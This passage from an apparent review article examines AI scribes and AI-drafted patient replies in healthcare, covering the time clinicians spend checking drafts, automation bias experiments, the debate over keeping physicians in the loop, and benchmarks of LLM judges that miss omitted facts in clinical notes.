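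*For the record*, a narrative review of scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, notes that few studies measure the burden of editing drafts. It cites a simulation in which clinicians needed a mean of 4.5 minutes to edit each one. At that rate, 20 notes would take an hour and a half.

### Drafted replies to patients

A patient's message is far shorter than a consultation, so checking a reply against it takes little time. Even so, several studies found that reading the drafts took up most or all of the time saved on writing.

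In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) timed 919 replies at a Dutch university hospital in 2024. Clinicians who kept at least a tenth of the draft's wording spent a median of 53 seconds reading before they began to reply, compared with 34 seconds for those who started from a blank page. Those who used the draft then wrote faster, taking 74 seconds rather than 88. The median total times, 153 and 157 seconds, did not differ significantly. Clinicians who opened a draft and discarded nearly all of it took 171 seconds. Clinicians chose when to use a draft, so the messages in each group may have differed.

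Two earlier American studies also found no overall saving. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) found that reading time at the University of California, San Diego, rose by 21.8% and replies grew 17.9% longer, while the time spent replying did not change significantly. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, from Stanford, found no change in reading, writing or total reply time.

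A New York University study of more than 55,000 messages found that clinicians saved about 20 seconds when they used the draft, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. But clinicians used drafts only about a fifth of the time, and the software displayed them regardless. The researchers estimated that reading both the draft and the patient's message takes 135% longer than reading the message alone. If clinicians use one draft in five and save 20 seconds each time, they save an average of 4 seconds a message. Spending 5 seconds on each unused draft would cancel that saving.

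Whether AI drafts save time also depends on how much editing they need. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), the researcher Burdick says physicians save about 25% of their time on shorter messages but may lose time if they have to rewrite three quarters of a draft. He guesses that the benefit is substantial only if they edit less than 30% of the content.

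### A large health system's yearly total

The Permanente Medical Group, which employs Kaiser Permanente's doctors in Northern California, has published figures for one of the largest deployments. Between October 2023 and December 2024, 7,260 of its physicians used an AI scribe in 2,576,627 patient encounters, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI scribes save 16K documentation hours at Permanente Medical Group*. That is about 2.06 million encounters a year.

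If each encounter produced a 3,000-word transcript, reading them all would take 433,000 hours a year. That is the full-time work of about 240 doctors, assuming each works 1,800 hours a year. Rereading only the notes, at 168 words each, would take about 24,000 hours a year, the work of about 13 doctors.

AMA's *AI scribes save 15,000 hours* (2025) reports that the group saved 15,791 hours of documentation time. That is 22 seconds per encounter, almost the same as in the UCLA trial. Reading the transcripts of those encounters would have taken about 541,000 hours, 34 times the time saved.

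### Proofreading as a new kind of work

Ohde and colleagues argue that clinicians face a new burden in proofreading text they did not write. A doctor who writes her own note decides what to include as she goes and knows which parts she was unsure of. With an AI draft, she has to work out what the software included, what it left out and whether each statement is true. The draft's fluent wording gives her little help in finding the parts that may be wrong.

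Christopher Myers and two co-authors call the burden of judging AI output "immense, almost superhuman", according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx*. Doctors can err by trusting bad output or rejecting good output, and people tend to hold them more liable than the hospital or the vendor when a patient is harmed. *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* (Craven, 2026) quotes Chevon Rariy, a physician on the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, as saying that asking clinicians to audit every output is "not realistic or sustainable long term".

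Official guidance does not specify how much checking clinicians should do. In *Regulating the drafting fiction*, Atiku (2026) analysed 74 English-language documents from regulators, governments and health systems, 13 of them specifically about scribes. The guidance on scribes treats the clinician's verification as the central safeguard, but the documents do not define the support a clinician needs to detect fabrications and omissions in a particular visit. Atiku recommends that future guidance define a reasonable standard of verification and set aside protected time for it. Depending on the standard, checking could take 14 minutes a day or more than four hours.

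Some evidence also suggests that reviewing drafts is no more tiring than writing. Physicians with either scribe in the UCLA trial had burnout scores about 7% better than the control group's, and the Stanford message study found lower task load and emotional exhaustion but no time savings. However, these clinicians chose how to review the drafts, and nobody asked them to read every transcript, so we can infer little from these results about how tiring a full check would be.

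### Does a clinician need to read the transcript?

The doctor was in the room, so she may not need a transcript to notice a mistake in the draft. The Melbourne data offer some support for this. Of the 872 additions doctors made to the AI drafts, 722 (83%) contained information that was already in the transcript, so doctors often restored what the scribe had left out. The study did not count the omissions they failed to restore. MDedge describes an oncologist, Parikh, who reviews all his notes after each visit and easily caught a scribe repeatedly recording slightly raised prostate test results as disease progression.

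Memory is less dependable for small details, which are part of why clinicians value scribes. One clinician quoted in *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* said the software caught many details that the clinician might otherwise have forgotten. A doctor who would have forgotten a detail is also unlikely to notice when the scribe gets it wrong or leaves it out. Memory helps even less with portal messages, which often go to a nurse or doctor who did not see the patient.

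Software can also make checking faster by linking each sentence in the note to the passage of transcript behind it. No published study appears to have timed this, so the times given here are rough estimates. The AI notes in the Tortus study averaged 29 sentences. If each link opens a 40-word passage, checking them all would take about 5 minutes a note, or 1.6 hours for a day of 20 notes. A doctor who checks only eight sentences per note, on medication, allergies and the plan, would need about 27 minutes a day, which is still as much time as the most frequent users in Rotenstein and colleagues' study saved.

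Links work well for catching fabrications, because a false statement leads to a passage that doesn't support it. But if the output leaves out an allergy, there is no sentence to click on, so a doctor who followed every link could still miss the omission. Omissions are the most common kind of error in most audits by human reviewers.

Nobody fully audited human-written notes either, which is a fair objection to demanding a complete check of AI notes alone. Clinicians' own notes are also far from perfect. In the Wisconsin trial's sample of 6,110 notes, human-written ones scored 5.94 out of 10 for how well the documentation matched the final billing diagnoses, and AI-drafted ones scored 6.87. But a doctor can sign an AI draft without reading it, whereas she has to compose every sentence of a note she writes herself. A fault in an AI scribe can also put the same error into thousands of notes by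 different doctors. Hospitals therefore have reason to check AI notes more than they checked human-written ones, though not necessarily by having a doctor read every transcript. They could read a sample in full or have software do the first check.

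## How many errors do clinicians catch when they do check?

Doctors miss many errors in AI output even in experiments where reviewing it is their main task. In the test that most resembles sign-off, physicians missed about two thirds of the flawed replies to patients they reviewed. In other experiments, wrong AI advice led doctors to abandon correct answers. Some critics of sign-off want to keep clinicians in charge and give them better support, while another critique, a much-discussed article in JAMA, predicts that some care will soon be better without a clinician.

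### Why people overlook errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily and discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people with this bias act on wrong advice and overlook problems the system did not flag. A doctor reading a draft note might therefore sign a note that contains a fabrication or miss an omission.

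The usual explanation is limited attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who attributed over-reliance on automation to how people divide their attention between tasks. To check a draft properly, a doctor has to go back to the evidence, which takes effort she could spend on the next patient. If earlier drafts were mostly right, she has reason to check the next one less carefully. The draft also gives her an answer before she has worked out her own. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) notes that people may then struggle to consider alternatives to a plausible diagnosis, and that they scrutinise an output less when it matches what they already suspected.

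Vigilance decrement is a fall in attention over time when errors are rare. In the California study by Taylor and colleagues, physicians judged that about one draft note in 19 carried a risk of serious harm. A doctor with 20 patients a day would see about one such draft a day, and nothing would alert her if she missed it. If a better AI scribe made such errors in only one note in 400, she would see about one a month and would probably be less alert to it. Patients could still be safer, because even if her detection rate fell from 50% to zero, serious errors would get past her in one note in 400, compared with one in 38 before.

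Scribes may also weaken the memory that doctors rely on to check the notes. People remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they read it, so AHRQ warns that clinicians who use scribes may recall less about their patients.

### Flawed replies to patients

In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, twenty primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four drafts contained significant errors, which are listed in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One misspelled a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. In the fourth, the AI mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication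 of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI drafts, four of which contained errors. On average, they missed 66.6% of the flawed drafts, and at least 13 physicians missed each error. Only five noticed the ketoacidosis error, and one physician corrected all four drafts. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

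Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the flawed drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft and left the error in. A hospital that counts edits as proof of careful review would misjudge these cases.

The researchers suggested that vigilance decrement may explain the misses, since most of the drafts were sound. Their study can't confirm this because it did not vary the error rate, and four flawed drafts in 18 is a high rate. It also had no comparison group of physicians who wrote their own replies. Some of the 15 who missed the ketoacidosis might have missed it without AI.

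### Wrong answers about diagnosis

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. Forty-four physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

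Physicians given sound advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given some wrong advice averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the sound-advice group and 76.1% in the group given some wrong advice. If the wrong advice lowered reasoning scores only in the three cases that contained it, it lowered them by about 28 points in those cases, twice the average difference.

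*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up the readers' trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when the suggestion was wrong.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which the AI made errors by itself. Pathologists made 5,264 readings with AI help, and the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of them. The pathologists reached the right diagnosis in only 26 of those 120, and in 93 their diagnosis matched the AI's mistake. In 81 of the 93, the same pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. In the other 12, the pathologist had been right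 without the AI but gave its wrong answer when using it. Automation bias therefore explains few of the 93 missed errors.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone, then saw the AI's answers with citations and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 31 of 48 decisions.

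The table compares these results with Agweyu and colleagues' audit of live visits in Kenya, where clinicians adopted harmful advice at least partly in 67 of 115 visits.

| Task | AI errors counted | Share that did not get through |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to patients' messages | 4 flawed drafts for each of 20 physicians | About 33% |
| Mammograms | 12 wrong suggestions for each of 27 radiologists | 20% to 46%, depending on experience |
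| Lung pathology | 120 wrong predictions | 22% |
| Dermatology questions | 48 wrong answers shown to physicians who had been right | 65% |
| Live primary care visits in Kenya | 115 harmful recommendations | 42% |

The dermatology figure is the highest partly because it leaves out physicians who didn't know the answer. The Kenyan clinicians may have ignored some of the harmful advice without recognising that it was harmful. Even so, clinicians let through more than half of the AI's errors in four of these five settings.

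### Do training, explanations or warnings help?

All 44 physicians in the 2025 trial had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included practice in evaluating their output. Wrong advice still misled physicians, but the trial can't show whether the course helped because both groups took it.

Experience helped in the mammogram study, but even very experienced radiologists were right only 45.5% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was correct.

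Explanations have not reliably helped clinicians catch AI errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. Citations can even make clinicians more likely to abandon a right answer. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 decisions (92%) when they thought no citation supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) when they thought one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign the citations. But the finding matters for tools such as OpenEvidence, which early studies found sometimes misinterpreted real sources.

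Doctors may not notice that an AI is wrong even when they see their patients' results. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) showed 105 physicians a series of 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% without it. After each decision, the physician saw whether the patient had recovered. Physicians still gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others, and afterwards rated it as more effective in the first group.

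In a second experiment, 118 physicians gave a drug that did nothing to 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive, and rated its effectiveness in them at 67.6 out of 100. Because 70% of patients recovered anyway, treating many of them produced many apparent successes. The researchers advise caution in applying this to real practice, where doctors know much more about each patient.

Warnings have the best evidence so far. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomly assigned 72 physicians trained in AI to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations with or without a warning system. As in the 2025 trial, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. The warning system showed physicians ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, and gave each recommendation an accuracy rating and a red, amber or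 green light. Each rating was the average of scores from three other language models. Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the individual ratings together, so it is unclear which one helped. The individual ratings also depend on whether the other models can spot the error. A green light on a wrong recommendation might reassure a doctor in the same way as a citation that seems to support it.

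Removing time pressure may not make clinicians much less likely to follow wrong AI advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 AI-supported assessments (about 7%), the expert dropped a correct judgment because of wrong advice. The rate was about the same with and without time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger when experts had to hurry.

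### The charge that review is symbolic

In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (JAMA, March 2024), Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter argued against relying on sign-off because human vigilance is too unreliable to be the main protection. They also proposed ways to design systems that help clinicians stay vigilant. Most of the experiments above came later and support their concern.

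Two articles from 2026 question whom it serves to have clinicians check AI output. In one of them, *Clinician in the loop* (BMJ, May 2026), Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that it moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. They describe an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, while the AI flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the AI's output, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision, and she may be liable if the nodule turns out to be cancer. Overriding the AI is the harder choice for her even though she has noticed the disagreement and may well be right, and tests of error detection don't measure that pressure.

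Abulibdeh and colleagues call human oversight of healthcare AI "symbolic rather than substantive" in *Who's really in the loop?* (Lancet, June 2026). They argue that clinicians lack the time to question outputs and that a single reviewer can't see harm that falls mainly on particular groups of patients. A doctor might treat one such patient a month and never notice a pattern. They want communities to have the authority to suspend harmful systems, and liability to shift from clinicians to the organisations that build and deploy the tools. They add that relying on a clinician always being available for oversight is unrealistic in countries where each clinician has a very large number of patients.

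Calling clinician review "symbolic" only partly fits the evidence. Physicians who send a flawed draft unedited add little protection, but those in the message study corrected about a third of the flawed drafts, and the Kenyan clinicians did not adopt 48 of 115 harmful recommendations. Removing their review without a replacement would let those errors through as well.

### Can a human checker make a better AI worse?

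*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues, JAMA, August 2026) argues that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. It also argues that once AI alone is consistently better than a physician alone, adding a physician to correct its errors "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". Emanuel and colleagues expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work by 2030.

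Two of the four authors have a financial interest in that future. Neal Khosla is chief executive of the health technology company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai Health, OpenAI and other AI ventures, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). Ezekiel Emanuel, the first author, is a bioethicist and former White House adviser.

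The argument does not require doctors to be careless. Let e be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, c the share of those that the doctor corrects, and w the share of sound outputs that she changes to something wrong. Her review improves the overall result only if

e × c > (1 − e) × w

Suppose a clinician corrects a third of an AI's errors. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, her review reduces the total number of errors as long as she introduces errors into fewer than 3.7% of the correct outputs. The limit drops to about 0.7% if the AI is wrong in only 2% of cases, and it keeps falling as the AI improves. This calculation counts all errors equally, but a clinician might reasonably accept several unnecessary tests to prevent one death.

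In the lung pathology trial, for example, the counts imply that pathologists were right in about 83% of readings without AI and 91% with it, while the AI's own predictions for these cases were right about 98% of the time. The pathologists corrected 26 of the AI's errors but ended up wrong in 366 readings where the AI had been right.

Doctors can also give good advice too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them on one standard measure, yet its help did not improve their accuracy on average. Emanuel and his co-authors cite a related tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people override an algorithm even after learning it is more accurate.

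Their broadest evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each result is an effect size, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Comparison | Average effect |
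|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| – where AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| – where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| – in tasks of choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| – in tasks of creating something, such as text | +0.19 (not statistically significant) |

In one of the experiments, for example, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the same AI again 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

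The meta-analysis supports the JAMA article's general claim, but most of the experiments predate today's language models, and the participants included online workers and students as well as doctors. Results also varied widely. Vaccaro and colleagues do not conclude that combining people and AI is a bad idea. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their average effect was positive but small and not statistically significant.

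*AI Consilium* describes two newer medical trials, one of treatment decisions and a 2026 trial of diagnosis, in which language models improved physicians' performance. Physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial. This is a reason to doubt that physicians add accuracy on such tasks, but it doesn't show that they reduce it.

How clinicians and AI work together may also matter. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies by Liu and colleagues, which found that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed work to the other in sequence. Sign-off is usually sequential, with the software finishing its draft before the clinician starts to check it.

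### The American Medical Association's answer

The American Medical Association (AMA) rejects the JAMA article's conclusion. "Physicians have to be in the loop," its chief executive, John Whyte, says in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). The association's new framework, written with the Digital Medicine Society, treats clinical judgment and human connection as lasting responsibilities of the physician. Whyte argues that practicing medicine involves more than performing a diagnostic test. The AMA has an interest here too, since it represents physicians.

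Whyte also disputes the JAMA article's evidence, saying that some of the studies it cites are simulations and some contradict its conclusions, according to IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Wired. He points to a February 2026 article in Nature, which found that most patients struggled to get the medical advice they needed from a chatbot. Emanuel replied that the JAMA article makes a prediction about four years from now, when AI will be much better.

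In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji objects that much of the evidence measures steps in care rather than results. He cites the randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which AI advice improved treatment plans but not the rate of treatment failure. That trial compared clinicians with and without AI, so it can't show how AI would do alone.

Robert Wachter, who co-wrote the 2024 article on clinicians' limited vigilance, does not think those limits justify removing the clinician. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), he calls the JAMA authors' argument too techno-optimistic. He agrees that AI will learn to make sense of messy real cases, but thinks patients will still value what physicians provide beyond diagnosing and choosing treatment.

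In a survey by Sermo, an online physicians' network, 99% shared the AMA's view that physicians should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*. But the experiments give little reason to think that final authority alone makes physicians good at catching errors. A doctor could keep overall responsibility without checking every output. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the chest X-ray study, proposes that AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they are unsure.

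### Do these experiments predict daily practice?

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most of the randomised evidence on AI advice comes from written cases or structured tasks. A written case gives the doctor and the AI the same information, already selected and put into words. In a clinic, the doctor may notice that a patient is short of breath or seems confused, and the AI may have no record of it. The doctor can also ask another question or order a test. Experiments that leave out these chances to gather information may underestimate how many errors doctors would catch.

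These studies may overestimate how many errors clinicians catch in other ways. Wrong outputs made up 22% of the drafts in the message study, 30% of the later mammogram suggestions and half of the recommendations in the trials with deliberate errors. If clinicians pay less attention when errors are rarer, they could catch a smaller share in practice. Doctors in clinics also face interruptions and have patients waiting. Nobody has measured the net effect of these influences.

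The JAMA paper acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulations. In one study it cites, a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians who worked without AI, colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Because the physicians did not use AI, the comparison does not show how a physician's review would change the AI's results. To test the claim about human checkers, researchers would have to compare AI alone with AI plus a clinician on real patients and track the patients' outcomes. Current rules on liability and payment make such a study difficult.

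*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real care that found no sign that doctors simply copy what AI gives them. The trial compared notes from physicians who had the chatbot's assistance with notes from physicians who did not. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This suggests that the physicians kept reasoning for themselves, but the comparison did not test whether they would have caught an error.

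The JAMA argument is weakest for scribes' notes, because the doctor was present at the visit and has information the software doesn't. If she looked at a rash without describing it aloud, only she can say whether the note is right. People and AI also tend to work better together on writing tasks. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, a study of explanations for end-of-life care, healthcare professionals gave high marks for medical validity to 85.4% of AI drafts revised by physicians, compared with 64.6% of texts by physicians alone and 53.3% of texts by AI alone. Replies to portal messages are closer to the written cases in the experiments, because the person checking the draft may have little more information about the patient than the software has.

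## Can a second AI model find the errors?

A second AI model can find some of the errors. LLM judges are good at spotting content that a scribe added or altered, but most are little better than chance at detecting omissions. Omissions are the most common error in most audits by human reviewers. Having software list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note works better, but in an August 2026 benchmark, the best method of this kind still missed almost two thirds of the notes with an omission.

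AI judges are appealing because they are fast and cheap. The judge described in *Artificial Authority* scored each summary of a patient's records in 22 seconds, while a physician took about ten minutes. Its scores agreed with the physicians' at 0.818 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A basic judge in the August benchmark cost about half a cent per note.

### How the checks work

The simplest check is a single LLM judge. The software puts the transcript, the draft note and a set of instructions into one prompt, and the model returns a verdict or a score. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), by Fox, Markham and colleagues, who created the benchmark, prints the full instructions of a judge that their company runs in production. The model has to decide whether a clinician would form "a meaningfully different understanding of the patient" from the note than the transcript supports.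 It should flag invented content, reversed facts and conclusions that go beyond the conversation, and accept paraphrase and standard abbreviations. Under these instructions omissions don't count as errors, so a hospital that relied on this judge alone would get no warning about a missing allergy, even if the judge worked as intended.

A judge can also check the text one statement at a time. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) does this to check summaries of hospital stays against the patient's record. It splits the summary into sentences or smaller claims and searches the record for the facts most relevant to each one (the top 50 in one of the best set-ups). A language model then decides whether those facts support the statement. To test it, at least three clinicians labelled each of 13,070 statements about 100 patients. VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' labels 93.2% of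 the time, while the highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%, according to Open Source For You's *Open VeriFact-BHC From Stanford Sets New Standard For Verifying Clinical AI Text*. Researchers with approved access can download the labels from PhysioNet's *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (2026).

VeriFact could agree with clinicians most of the time and still miss most false statements. The AI-written summaries drew on the same records that the system searched, so the records supported most of the statements, and a checker that approved everything would also have had high agreement. In the preprint, agreement on AI-written summaries also varied with how the software split the text, from 92.7% for whole sentences to 88.8% for smaller claims. VeriFact checks only what a summary contains, so it can't detect facts that the summary leaves out.

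In fact-listing, the software lists the facts that the transcript establishes, without seeing the note, and then checks whether the note includes each one. If the patient said that penicillin gives her a rash, the list includes a penicillin allergy, and the software checks whether the note records it. Clinicians can also write the list. Shah (2026), of the software company Canvas Medical, describes a method in which 20 clinicians wrote 1,646 scoring guides for 823 cases, so that software could score each new version of an AI tool on those cases without further help from the clinicians. This method suits repeated testing on known cases, but clinicians could not write a guide for every new visit.

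Disagreement among several models can also signal a possible error. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford monitor for a tool that detects brain bleeds on scans. Five other models with different architectures analyze the same scan, and the share that agree with the tool becomes a confidence score from 0% to 100%. If only one of the five agrees, the radiologist knows to look more closely or ask a colleague. The monitor doesn't need access to the tool's internals, which makers usually keep closed.

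The researchers tested the monitor on nearly 3,000 imaging studies. When the tool reported a bleed, the monitor's warnings improved accuracy enough to justify the false alarms. When the tool reported no bleed and bleeds were rare, false alarms often outweighed the gain in accuracy. The monitor also performed differently across gender, age and racial groups. Each new use needs its own labelled training data.

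The brain-bleed tool predicts yes or no rather than generating text, so agreement is easy to count. Two good notes of the same visit can differ in almost every sentence, so models that check generated text need a narrower question to vote on. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, a jury of language models voted on whether a summary contained specific key facts and reliably replicated expert judgment.

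### A benchmark of missing facts

To measure whether judges detect omissions, researchers need notes known to be missing a specific fact. Clinicians' own notes are a poor reference standard. Fox and colleagues used language models to audit 98 clinician-written notes from two public datasets and found material discrepancies with the transcript in all of them, with an average of 10.7 per note in one dataset and 7.1 in the other.

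The researchers built their answer key from the consultation transcripts. A language model listed the facts in each consultation, three model critics checked the list, and the researchers corrected the clinician's note to match it. They then removed, added or altered one fact in the corrected note and kept an unaltered copy. Removing a fact was hard because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place in the note. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, 55 failed a check by other models.

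The benchmark has 500 pairs of notes, 298 with an omission and 202 with added or altered content. The main tests used 495 of these pairs, from 112 consultations. Eight judge designs, all running on the same GPT-family model, covered every combination of three choices: whether to check only that the transcript supports the note or also that the note is complete, whether to give a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether to use one answer or combine eight.

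The paired score in the table is the share of pairs in which the judge rated the flawed note below the same note without the error, with ties counting as half. For example, one judge ranked 27% of the omission pairs correctly and tied on 63%, which gives 0.27 + 0.63 ÷ 2 = 0.585. A judge that guessed would score 0.5.

| What the judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Paired score, added or altered content | Paired score, omissions | Detection rate, omissions | False-alarm rate |
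|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
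| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

All eight judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. Even these scores overstate how well the judges would perform in a hospital, which has no clean version of the note for comparison. The last two columns give the results when the judges saw one note at a time. The two designs that detected about 40% of the omissions also flagged about a third of the clean notes. The others flagged notes with an omission about as often as clean ones.

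The gap also appeared with a Gemini-family judge, whose paired score was 0.96 for added or altered content and 0.68 for omissions. That judge was more useful on single notes, detecting 19.9% of the omissions with a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, so results depend partly on the model. People may not show the same gap. The physicians in the simulation had a different task, reviewing flawed replies to patients, but they caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each.

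### Why rewording and voting did not help

Omissions are harder for a judge to find than false statements because they leave no words in the note to check against the transcript. AbsenceBench, a 2025 study cited by Fox and colleagues, found the same pattern outside medicine. Given an original document and an edited copy, models found insertions well but scored 56.9% lower, on average, on deletions. The study attributed this to attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates the words in its input to one another, because a gap contains no words to attend to. Marking each gap with a placeholder removed much of the difference, but someone checking a clinical note can't mark a gap without already knowing what is missing.

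The benchmark team tried several easier remedies:

- **Asking about completeness.** This raised detection, but false alarms rose with it. The judge had become readier to flag any note.
- **Voting.** Combining eight answers raised the paired score on omissions by 0.036 on average.
- **Rewording.** Deleting the line that says omissions are not errors lowered the production judge's paired score from 0.518 to 0.505. An explicit instruction to report omissions raised it to 0.556.
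- **Automatic prompt-writing.** An optimiser called GEPA rewrote the prompts by studying their mistakes. Its most promising prompt gained 5.2 percentage points on the consultations used to select it, then did 2.3 points worse than the original on new ones.

The eight judges ran without step-by-step reasoning, which kept them close to the cost limits of commercial checks. Giving one of them a large reasoning budget raised its paired score on omissions from 0.570 to 0.670 on a held-out part of the benchmark. Fact-listing scored 0.786 on the same notes without a large reasoning budget.

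### What fact-listing recovered

Two methods produced usable results. One is a pipeline of separate steps:

1. A model lists about 39 clinically important facts from the transcript alone.
2. A second model removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity.
3. A judge decides whether the note records each fact fully, partly or not at all, and another call rechecks the facts that seem to be missing.
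4. The software flags the note if any fact graded critical is missing.

On the held-out notes, the last step's rule about critical facts detected 20.6% of the omissions, while flagging notes that covered too small a share of the facts detected 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate. One missing fact in 38 barely changes the share, so clean notes covered 95.3% on average and notes with an omission 92.9%. On the full benchmark, the detection rate was 24.6% and the false-alarm rate was 2.7%.

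The other method uses a single prompt, written by GEPA, that tells the model to list the transcript's facts and then check each one. It worked poorly until the team allowed the model to reason. The team ran the prompt three times per note and flagged the note if at least two runs scored it below 10 out of 10. This method detected 36.9% of the omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. It detected 58.9% of the omissions graded critical, compared with 39.7% for the pipeline.

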